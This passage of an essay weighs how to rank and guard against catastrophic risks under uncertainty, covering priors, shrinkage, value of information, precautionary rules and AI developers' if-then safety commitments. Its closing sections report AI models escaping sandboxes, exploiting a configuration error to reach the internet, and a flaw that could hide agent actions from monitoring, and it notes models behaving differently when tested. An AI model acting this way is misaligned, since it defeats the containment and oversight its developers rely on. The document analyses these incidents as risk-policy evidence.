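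Garfinkel compares this with two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being the kind that pays out. A player can look up the first machine's model number and will probably find that it never pays. The second machine has no markings, so the player can't look it up. A player who finds that the first machine never pays should prefer the second, although it probably never pays either.

Garfinkel thinks climate change is like the first machine, because scientists have tested models, records of past temperature changes and precise concepts. Someone studying misaligned AI has to rely on abstract arguments, rough analogies and the behaviour of systems that may differ greatly from later ones. Even if AI were safe, it would be hard to become confident of that. He concludes that the ranking may mostly reflect how hard AI is to analyse, and that it is still reasonable to worry about AI most. People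 who do should accept that they will probably look too worried in hindsight.

The official's credences are unbiased in this example. Investigating a threat has a 90% chance of lowering her credence to about 0% and a 10% chance of raising it to about 100%, which averages 10%.

One of Garfinkel's readers pointed out that the argument works only if there are few candidate threats. If the official could investigate 20 threats, the chance that none proved major would be 12%. She would probably find one that was both real and well understood, and the unclear threat would no longer come first. Garfinkel agreed. He thinks only a handful of threats look so serious on first hearing, and suggests nuclear war, pandemics, AI, nanotechnology, climate change and overpopulation. He includes overpopulation because he thinks a reader of Ehrlich's book in the 1960s could reasonably have given its warning a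 credence of about 10%.

Another reader thought 10% was far too high a starting estimate. He expected that investigating threats that merely sounded plausible would lower his estimate to 1% in 99 cases out of 100. Even if the remaining case were certain doom, his estimate before investigating should be at most 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 2%. Garfinkel replied that most proposed threats, such as the collapse of honeybee populations, deserve less than 1%, and that he meant 10% only for the most plausible ones.

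Starting each threat at 2% instead of 10% doesn't change the order if every threat is either major or negligible. There is then a 94% chance that three investigated threats all prove negligible, in which case the uninvestigated fourth still ranks first, at 2%. But real hazards are rarely so simple. If research put the chance of catastrophe from nuclear war at 3%, an unclear threat would rank above it with a starting estimate of 10% but below it with one of 2%.

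### The optimiser's curse

In 2006, the decision researchers James Smith and Robert Winkler described a problem with rankings that seems to lead to the opposite advice. Someone who picks the highest of several noisy estimates will usually pick one that is too high, even if none of the estimates is biased. They called this the optimiser's curse. A company that always hires the builder who promises the largest savings will usually be disappointed, because the largest promise is the one most likely to be an overestimate.

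The curse is worse when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose ten hazards all have a true probability of 1 in 10,000. Experts typically overestimate or underestimate nine of them by a factor of two, and the tenth by a factor of a hundred. The tenth then has about a 41% chance of ranking first, instead of the 10% it would have if all the estimates were equally good. When it does rank first, its estimate is typically more than 40 times too high. It is almost as likely to rank last, but hazards at the bottom of a list get little attention.

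The cure is shrinkage, which means moving a noisy estimate towards the prior, and further the noisier it is. Probabilities of catastrophe vary over many powers of ten, so it is convenient to work with their logarithms. If the prior has a spread of τ and the estimate has a typical error of σ, both measured in factors of ten, the estimate gets this share of the weight:

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If a prior is centred on 1 in 10,000 with a spread of one factor of ten, most hazards have between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An expert estimates that a new hazard has a 10% chance, three factors of ten above the centre. If her typical error is half a factor of ten, or about threefold, her estimate gets 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the weight. The combined estimate is 2.4 factors of ten above the centre, or 2.5%.

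| Typical error of the 10% estimate | Weight on the estimate | Median after shrinkage | Mean after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a factor of ten | 80% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| One factor of ten | 50% | 0.32% | 1.2% |
| Two factors of ten | 20% | 0.04% | 0.33% |

The means are higher than the medians because the probability could be far above the median but cannot be below zero. Calculating expected loss requires the mean, so an official who used the median for the noisiest estimate would understate the expected loss about eightfold.

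Shrinkage therefore lowers an unclear estimate of 10% to about a third of 1%, but a clear estimate of 10% to just under 5%. Applying it to Ord's list would lower AI much further than asteroids, but it would also count the prior twice. Ord meant his 1 in 10 for AI as his overall credence after weighing everything he knew, including how weak the evidence was. Raw estimates, such as a figure that comes straight from one model or one chain of argument, do need shrinking.

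### The prior decides the order

Garfinkel's argument seems to favour unclear risks and the optimiser's curse seems to count against them, but both rely on the principle that weak evidence should leave an estimate close to the prior. Garfinkel's prior is 10%, so the estimate for the unclear risk stays near 10%. The prior in the shrinkage example is 1 in 10,000, so the estimate for the unclear risk falls most of the way back to that.

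The larger the error in an estimate, the more the result depends on the centre of the prior. Moving the centre from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 raises the median after shrinkage from 2.5% to 6.3% with the threefold error. With the hundredfold error, the median rises from 0.04% to 1.6%, a fortyfold increase. If research has firmly established another hazard at 0.5%, the hazard with the hundredfold error ranks below it under the first prior and above it under the second, by median and by mean. Two officials with the same evidence about AI but different priors could therefore disagree about whether it ranks above or below the other hazard.

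Garfinkel observes that people often start from very different priors without stating them. People who are very worried about AI sometimes ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone. That question makes sense only if one starts with a high credence and needs evidence to lower it. He says that he, like many others, starts with a low credence and needs arguments to raise it.

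The best argument for a high prior rests on how powerful AI may become. One of Garfinkel's readers thought that if people were going to build systems more capable than themselves, a 50% chance of existential catastrophe might be a reasonable starting point. In his view, evidence that AI will become that powerful justifies serious worry even without much evidence about how it would cause a catastrophe, and evidence about its power is easier to get. The 50% is conditional on such systems being built, so someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of that happening this century would start at 20%.

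People who start with a low prior point out that most stories about the end of the world have been false, that an inventive person can easily make up more, and that each story requires many details to be true. They can also cite the long survival of the human species, but that is evidence only that natural risks are low, and it cannot justify a low prior for the risk from a new technology.

Neither side can settle the dispute with base rates, because they disagree about which reference class AI belongs to. The prior should be low if AI is one more predicted apocalypse, and higher if it is the arrival of a more capable rival. The reference classes Freitas-Groff collected gave probabilities of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a range that includes the estimates of almost everyone in the dispute. A ranking should therefore show AI's position under at least two priors and explain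 what sort of person would hold each.

### Moving to risks that are harder to examine

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that writers on existential risk have exaggerated many dangers. As researchers examined hazards such as climate change and found that extinction was unlikely, attention shifted towards AI and engineered pandemics, where outsiders find it much harder to check the claims. He regards this shift as a reason for doubt, because nobody can correct claims that they cannot examine.

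Garfinkel's model shows that such a shift in attention can happen without anyone reasoning badly. If three threats out of four turn out to be minor, a sensible person will move her attention to the fourth. The pattern that worries Thorstad is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of bias.

But the model also treats the threats as independent, and Thorstad's criticism shows why that assumption is weak. If the same people proposed all four threats by the same kind of reasoning, three failures are evidence about the quality of their judgment. If the official thinks it equally likely that 19% or 1% of their warnings are right, her initial credence in each warning is 10%. Her credence in the next warning should fall to about 7.4% after three failures and about 3.1% after ten.

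Thorstad's point matters more or less for AI depending on who gave the earlier warnings. It counts somewhat against a writer who was wrong about several catastrophes and now warns about AI, but much less against a computer scientist who never warned of anything else.

Funding whatever is hardest to examine could also tie up money indefinitely. Asteroid researchers can finish their survey and report that the risk is low, which frees money for other work, but a programme on an unclear risk may never reach that point, and people whose salaries depend on it have little reason to finish quickly. A funder could reduce this danger by asking applicants to state in advance what result would lower their estimate of the risk.

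### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The largest risk is not always the best use of money. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), written by an American funder at an early stage of its work on the subject, is organised around three questions: what the problem is, what could be done about it, and who else is working on it. Such questions correspond to a framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness, which many funders now use. A common version multiplies three quantities:

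1. Importance is the good done for each percentage point of the problem solved.
2. Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each percentage increase in resources.
3. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources for each extra dollar.

The percentages cancel out, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Suppose one hazard has an expected loss of 80,000 deaths a year and already receives $10 billion a year, while another has an expected loss of 8,000 deaths a year and receives $10 million. Assume that a 1% increase in spending would reduce either hazard's expected loss by 0.01%. An extra $1 million increases spending on the first hazard by 0.01% and saves 0.08 lives a year. The same amount increases spending on the second by 10% and saves 8 lives a year, a hundred times as many, because the second hazard receives so little money to begin with.

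How preventable the hazards are can also reverse a ranking. A supereruption is several hundred times more likely than the impact of a 3 km asteroid, according to RAND's figures. But RAND found no credible way to prevent an eruption, while astronomers can look for asteroids and engineers are testing ways to deflect them. Money for prevention may therefore do more good if spent on asteroids. Officials should separately compare measures for surviving the aftermath, such as better warnings.

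All three factors are hard to estimate for speculative risks. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, admitted that it did not have a strong understanding of how extra funding for work on global catastrophes would reduce risk. If an official doesn't know how an AI catastrophe would happen, she can't know what share of the problem a new laboratory would solve. A tractability estimate that is uncertain by a factor of a hundred adds as much noise to the ranking as an equally uncertain probability, so it also needs shrinkage.

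Neglect can also be a misleading criterion for ranking risks. A subject may have few researchers because others overlooked it, or because they looked and found nothing useful to do. With AI, the amount of existing work depends on what counts as safety work, because companies spend money on making their products reliable and only part of that work would help against loss of control.

### Research that would change the order

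An official who can't decide between two risks may do better to fund research first. In *Value of GCR Information*, Barrett (2017) applies a standard tool, the expected value of perfect information, to global catastrophic risks, using two types of near-Earth object as an example. This value is the difference between the result the official expects if she learns the truth before choosing and the result she expects if she chooses now. Barrett measures it by how much more cost-effectively the official could reduce the risk once she had the information.

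Suppose she has $100 million. Spending it on a well-understood hazard would save an expected 1,000 lives. Spending it on an unclear hazard would save 5,000 lives if the risk is major, which she gives a 10% chance, and none otherwise. That is an expected 500 lives, so without more information she should choose the well-understood hazard.

If she could learn the truth first, she would have a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 10% chance of saving 5,000, an average of 1,400. If the lives saved are proportional to the money left over, she could spend up to about $29 million to find out and still expect to save 1,000.

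Learning the truth is worth more when the decision is close. If she starts at 20%, the two hazards are tied and learning the truth is worth about $44 million. If she starts at 1%, it is worth less than $4 million, because the answer would almost never change her mind. Research that cannot change her choice has no value for this decision, even if it makes an estimate more precise. If a survey lowered Ord's figure for asteroids from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million, they would still rank far below AI and nuclear war on his list.

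Real studies give only partial information. If a study would detect a major risk 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm, its value in the original example falls from $29 million to about $19 million. A 5% detection rate would reduce it to about $2 million. Garfinkel's two slot machines differ in the same way, since a call to the manufacturer is worth paying for only if the machine has a model number. Some AI research may be closer to the 5% case, because models can behave differently when they detect a test. A funder could then do more good by paying for tests that models can't detect than by repeating existing ones.

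## Choosing precautions when the probabilities are not trusted

An official can fund research that might change her mind, but she often has to choose before the results arrive, using credences she would not defend in public. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, in a unit that covers both money and lives, and a precaution would halve that loss. If the precaution costs 10, it lowers her total expected loss when her credence in the catastrophe is above 2%, because 2% of the 500 saved is 10. If it costs 300, her credence has to be above 60%.

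| Choice | Loss without a catastrophe | Loss with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 0 | 1,000 |
| Precaution at a price of 10 | 10 | 510 |
| Precaution at a price of 300 | 300 | 800 |

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. If the catastrophe were extinction from AI, the expert's estimate would justify paying 10 for the precaution, but the superforecaster's wouldn't. Neither estimate would justify paying 300. An official who trusts neither could look for a rule that doesn't need a probability.

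### Rules that need no probability

Under maximin, she should pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Without the precaution she could lose 1,000, and with it she could lose at most 510 or 800, so she should buy it at either price. Because maximin doesn't use probabilities, she would have to pay even 499 to guard against a one in a trillion chance, since a loss of 999 is smaller than a loss of 1,000. Maximin can also lead to too little caution. If she faces another disaster that would cost 2,000 and that the precaution doesn't affect, buying the precaution even at 10 raises her worst possible loss from 2,000 to 2,010, so under maximin she should not buy it.

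Minimax regret uses more of the table. Regret is the difference between what she loses and the least she could have lost, given what happened, and she should pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. At a price of 10, buying the precaution brings a regret of 10 if no catastrophe comes. Not buying it brings a regret of 490 if one does, since she loses 1,000 and could have lost 510, so she should buy it. At a price of 300, the largest regrets are 300 for buying and 200 for not buying, so she should refuse.

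That seems more sensible, but with only two possible outcomes, minimax regret gives the same answer as assuming that the catastrophe has a 50% chance. It ignores any evidence that the real chance is higher or lower. The answer can also depend on an option she would never choose. Suppose a second precaution costs 600 and prevents the whole loss. She rejects it because her regret would be 600 if no catastrophe came. But its availability raises her largest regret from doing nothing from 200 to 400, so she should now buy the precaution for 300 that she had refused.

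Robust decision making, which RAND analysts helped develop, is a method for finding options that perform acceptably across many models. Suppose the chance of the catastrophe is 0.1%, 5% or 40%, depending on the model. If a precaution costs 10, it raises the expected loss, including its price, by 9.5 under the lowest estimate but lowers it by 15 and 190 under the other two. If it costs 300, it is worse than doing nothing under all three. An analyst would then try to redesign it, perhaps by spending 20 on preparations now and the other 280 only if a warning sign appears.

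This is the most useful of the three rules because it can lead to better options. But it doesn't include an estimate of how plausible each model is, so whoever chooses the models can strongly influence the result. If someone adds a model with a 90% chance of catastrophe, the precaution at 300 saves 150 under that model, and the analyst has to decide whether to take the model seriously, which is in effect a judgment of probability.

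### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is roughly the idea that people should guard against serious harm before science has proved that it is coming. Under the weak form, which few people dispute, uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures. Under the strong form, an activity must stop until its supporters show that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids too much, because precautions carry risks too. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people. Some precautions do great harm, as forced sterilisation did in India, and some could contribute to a catastrophe. A halt to AI research in careful countries might leave careless countries to build the most powerful systems, or delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic.

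Suppose the precaution in the worked case, at a price of 10, also adds a one percentage point chance of a different catastrophe that would cost 1,000. That adds 10 to the expected loss, so the official's credence in the original catastrophe has to be above 4% instead of 2% to justify the precaution. Under maximin, the official should now reject the precaution however small the added chance is, because the worst outcome with it is a loss of at least 1,010.

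The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a restricted form in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He borrows from John Rawls, who thought that maximin was reasonable only in special circumstances, and applies it when four conditions hold:

1. The people deciding have no probabilities, or have good reason to distrust the ones they have.
2. They care little about what they might gain beyond the outcome that maximin guarantees.
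3. The options that maximin rejects could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
4. The threats they consider are realistic and not just imaginable.

The official can easily meet the second condition at a price of 10, but probably not at 300, because she could spend that money on hospitals instead. The conditions also show why people disagree about applying the principle to AI. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases cares a great deal about the gains, and a sceptic doubts that the threat is realistic. Gardiner's version doesn't settle either dispute, but it shows what a supporter of precaution has to argue for.

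Sunstein offers a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Governments could give special attention to the worst case, but they would still have to count the risks that the precaution creates and look for the cheapest way to get the same protection. In practice this is close to robust decision making, with extra weight on the model that predicts the worst outcome.

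### A low bar for a hearing

Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His main example is the launch of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The day before, forecasters expected temperatures below freezing. Roger Boisjoly and four other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, concluded that launching was too dangerous. Boisjoly had warned his managers in writing six months earlier that the seals could fail and kill people.

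Thiokol's managers at first recommended delaying the launch. One NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation, and another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April to launch. The managers then overruled their engineers, the seals failed in the cold, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of losing a Shuttle, but when the physicist Richard Feynman asked its engineers, they put the risk at about one in 100.

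The launch is a good case for Price's principle because the precaution was small: the engineers wanted only a delay. It is weaker evidence that such warnings are usually right, since people remember this one because the Shuttle exploded.

Price applies the principle to an editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He admits that expertise is less clear-cut for AI than for the Shuttle, since Boisjoly's team had designed the part they were worried about. But he thinks the burden of proof falls on anyone who dismisses the risk, because eight billion people could die if they are wrong. He says *Nature* could not have had the expertise to be so sure.

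It is hard to say how low the acceptable risk should be. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit. Kent, who criticised the collider safety reports on the same question, started from British rules on nuclear waste and arrived at a far stricter limit. He also describes an interview in which the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have cancelled the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million.

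| Basis for the limit | Highest acceptable chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported view of the bomb tests | 3 in a million | 24,000 |
| Price's comparison with flying | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| Kent's comparison with nuclear waste | 1 in a million billion, per year | 0.000008 a year |

Kent expected critics to call his limit impossibly strict. He answered that physicists could have greatly lowered the bounds on collider risk by doing more theoretical work and starting with cautious experiments. That answer is fair for one machine and one well-understood theory. But nobody could show that advanced AI meets even Compton's limit, so a government that required such proof would in effect ban the technology.

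Price's principle is more convincing as a standard for which risks deserve attention than for which deserve action. If the official gives the catastrophe a 1% chance, the precaution isn't worth buying even at 10. But a perfect test would have a 1% chance of showing that the precaution is needed, and buying it would then save a net 490, so she should pay up to 4.9 for the test. The larger the possible loss, the lower the credence at which a given test is worth its price.

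### What a false alarm costs

Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares hospitals with courts. An emergency department treats many people for suspected heart attacks who turn out to be well, because sending home a real case could kill someone. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad. In both places, the right threshold depends on what each mistake costs:

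threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed alarm)

In the worked case, these costs are the regrets. At a price of 10 the threshold is 10 / (10 + 490), or 2%, and at a price of 300 it is 300 / (300 + 200), or 60%.

An official who acts at a credence of exactly 2% should expect 49 false alarms for every real one. The false alarms waste 490 and the real one saves 490, so she breaks even, provided people still respond to the real one. Each false alarm may also reduce public trust, and if that loss is worth another 10, the threshold rises to nearly 4%. She may also lose her job long before the real alarm, as Sencer did after the 1976 vaccination campaign.

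### Pascal's mugging

If larger stakes always justify acting on less evidence, someone can exploit the rule by inventing large stakes. In a puzzle by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Nick Bostrom later developed, an unarmed stranger demands money and makes an enormous threat. Suppose he says he will use magic powers to kill a trillion trillion people unless a passer-by gives him $10. She is almost certain he is lying, but if she gives his story even a one in a trillion chance of being true, the expected loss is a trillion deaths, and under this rule she should pay. If she still hesitates, he can threaten to kill more people.

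The puzzle is called Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because an eternity is at stake. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* warns of the same problem in arguments about extinction that count everyone who might ever live. Kent crudely estimates that destroying the Earth would prevent about 10^17 future lives. A one in a trillion chance of extinction would then have an expected loss of 100,000 lives, so almost any story about extinction could outrank almost any ordinary problem.

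Philosophers have proposed several limits, and each has a price:

- **Ignore tiny probabilities.** An official could treat any chance below one in a million as zero. But a factory with 1,000 parts, each with a one in two million chance of causing a disaster, has a total risk of about one in 2,000, and she would ignore every part of it.
- **Cap the harm.** If no outcome can count as worse than some maximum, the stranger gains nothing by naming larger numbers. Beyond the cap, though, killing twice as many people counts as no worse.
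- **Lower the prior as the stakes rise.** Very few people are ever in a position to decide the fate of a trillion others, so a claim to be one of them should start with a very low credence. If credence falls at least as fast as the stakes rise, larger threats stop being more persuasive. Nobody has shown that it should always fall that fast.
- **Look for the opposite story.** Paying the stranger might provoke some other wizard who hates extortion. If both stories are equally baseless, they cancel out.

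Lowering the prior is the most promising of these limits, because it treats the stranger's claim as bad evidence instead of changing what counts as a harm. It resembles the shrinkage that corrects noisy estimates in a ranking.

Price replies to the mugging objection that any practical response has to depend on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that AI researchers give probabilities that are far from tiny. If the chance of catastrophe really is a few per cent, ordinary insurance reasoning is enough and the objection is irrelevant. But this reply relies on the same numbers that Narayanan and Kapoor reject as guesses. Someone with good grounds for a credence of 3% can dismiss the mugging objection, but it still applies if the 3% comes only from the size of the threat.

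### Restrictions that need public reasons

Unlike Price, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who warn of the risk. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If two forecasters announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence, and the public should be able to ask the same about AI. Because even a 1% chance of losing billions of lives would seem to justify drastic measures, Narayanan and Kapoor want to know where the 1% comes from. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

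Better protection for power grids and hospital computers would pass the test, since it also stops ordinary criminals. If the precaution priced at 10 brought side benefits worth 15, the official could buy it whatever she believed about the catastrophe. Without side benefits it fails, because she loses 10 if the risk is zero. Taken literally, the test would also rule out fire insurance, because the premium is wasted if the house is certain not to burn.

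One reader answered that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which is hard to be confident of while holding that nobody can estimate the risk. The reader added that a good policy should also help if the risk is high. This is a sound objection to their confidence, but it doesn't justify restrictions, because being unable to rule out a danger doesn't show that a costly ban would reduce it.

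Their point about legitimacy doesn't depend on that confidence. Still, governments already impose costs based on disputed probabilities. The owner of a nuclear plant may have to pay for stronger walls because of logic-tree weights that no seismologist could fully justify. People accept this partly because nobody doubts that earthquakes happen, and there is no such agreement about loss of control over AI.

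Price and these critics could both accept funding research and tests even when the evidence is weak. They would still disagree about what to do if research never produces probabilities that most people accept.

### Acting on a preset observation

People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on what they would do if they saw a particular warning sign. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this idea for AI in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay development or release if the safeguards aren't ready.

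His main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The trigger might be a model that could give a college graduate with $50,000, six months and no special training more than a 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could release such a model only if determined users reliably failed to get this help from it. It would also have to store the model where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. If it could do neither, it should not even keep the model.

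The worked case shows why this could appeal to both sides. Suppose the catastrophe can happen only if AI gains some capability, and would then have a 70% chance of happening without the precaution. Someone who thinks the capability has a 10% chance of arriving gives the catastrophe a 7% chance, so she should not pay 300 now. If the capability arrives, that chance rises to 70% and she should pay. Promising to pay only in that case has an expected cost of 30 and an expected saving of 35. People who think the capability has a 1% or a 90% chance of arriving would also gain from the promise, provided they agree on the 70%.

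Developers also need a way to recognise the capability. Nobody can responsibly run the ideal experiment, which would be to give untrained people the model and see whether they could make and release a weapon. Researchers can have volunteers practise similar steps with harmless materials, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests consist only of questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on them is probably safe, but one that does well may still be unable to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. Developers may therefore set the trigger early, when tests suggest that the capability is close.

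A trigger can also look wrong by the time a model reaches it. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines what people would have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. It argues that companies should pause because models have since met or nearly met all its triggers. But a trigger written before anyone has seen the technology may be badly chosen. In 2024 Anthropic downgraded its trigger for a model's ability to copy itself and adapt, because it no longer thought the level it had chosen required stricter safeguards. Unless a developer changes a trigger well before any model comes close to it, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the developer has learned something or is avoiding the precautions it promised.

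### What happened to the pledges in 2026

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, promising to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with one that no longer includes that general promise. Anthropic (2026) explained that the capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. For biological weapons, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

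Anthropic had introduced the stricter safeguards in May 2025 without proof of danger, so the commitment did lead to a precaution. It did less to persuade governments and rival companies, because the ambiguous results gave them little reason to act.

The other reason for the change was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards will set the pace. It now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model for as long as it thinks it has a clear lead. It also promises to delay if all its serious competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse.

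Competition changes the results of the worked case. If one company's precaution prevents only a tenth of the loss because its rivals take none, a precaution priced at 10 is worth taking only above a credence of 10%, and one priced at 300 is never worth taking. This is a sound reason to make some promises conditional. But every developer can give the same reason, and none will pause if each waits for the others.

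Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise was weaker than many people believed, because it had an exception for when competitors lacked similar safeguards. It also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger a costly pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, but they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they note that the company will largely judge its own progress. A published report of high risk would also alarm people less than a pause would.

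Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always change its policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it could not. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust and asks how far the company broke its promises. Anthropic had issued four more versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* by 8 July. Frequent revision is sensible while the science is young, but other people cannot rely much on a promise that the company can rewrite every few weeks.

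OpenAI did pause later that year, in response to incidents rather than a score on a capability test. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox (an isolated test environment). OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October after tightening its security and blocking internet access.

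The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their sandboxes, and some used previously unknown software flaws to reach the live internet. The company says it fixed the flaws before restarting. So the pause provided information as well as protection, with a loss much closer to 10 than to 300. It also shows that a company can stop briefly while its rivals continue, though this is poor evidence about whether one could stop for a year.

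An incident is a clearer trigger than a test score, because once a model has reached the internet, nobody has to argue about whether it could. But waiting for incidents works only if the early ones are small enough to survive. It also doesn't settle who decides when to restart. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the repairs. Kent wanted physicists to agree on acceptable risks before an experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in it. A similar rule for AI training would name in advance the outsiders who must check the repairs before a company restarts.
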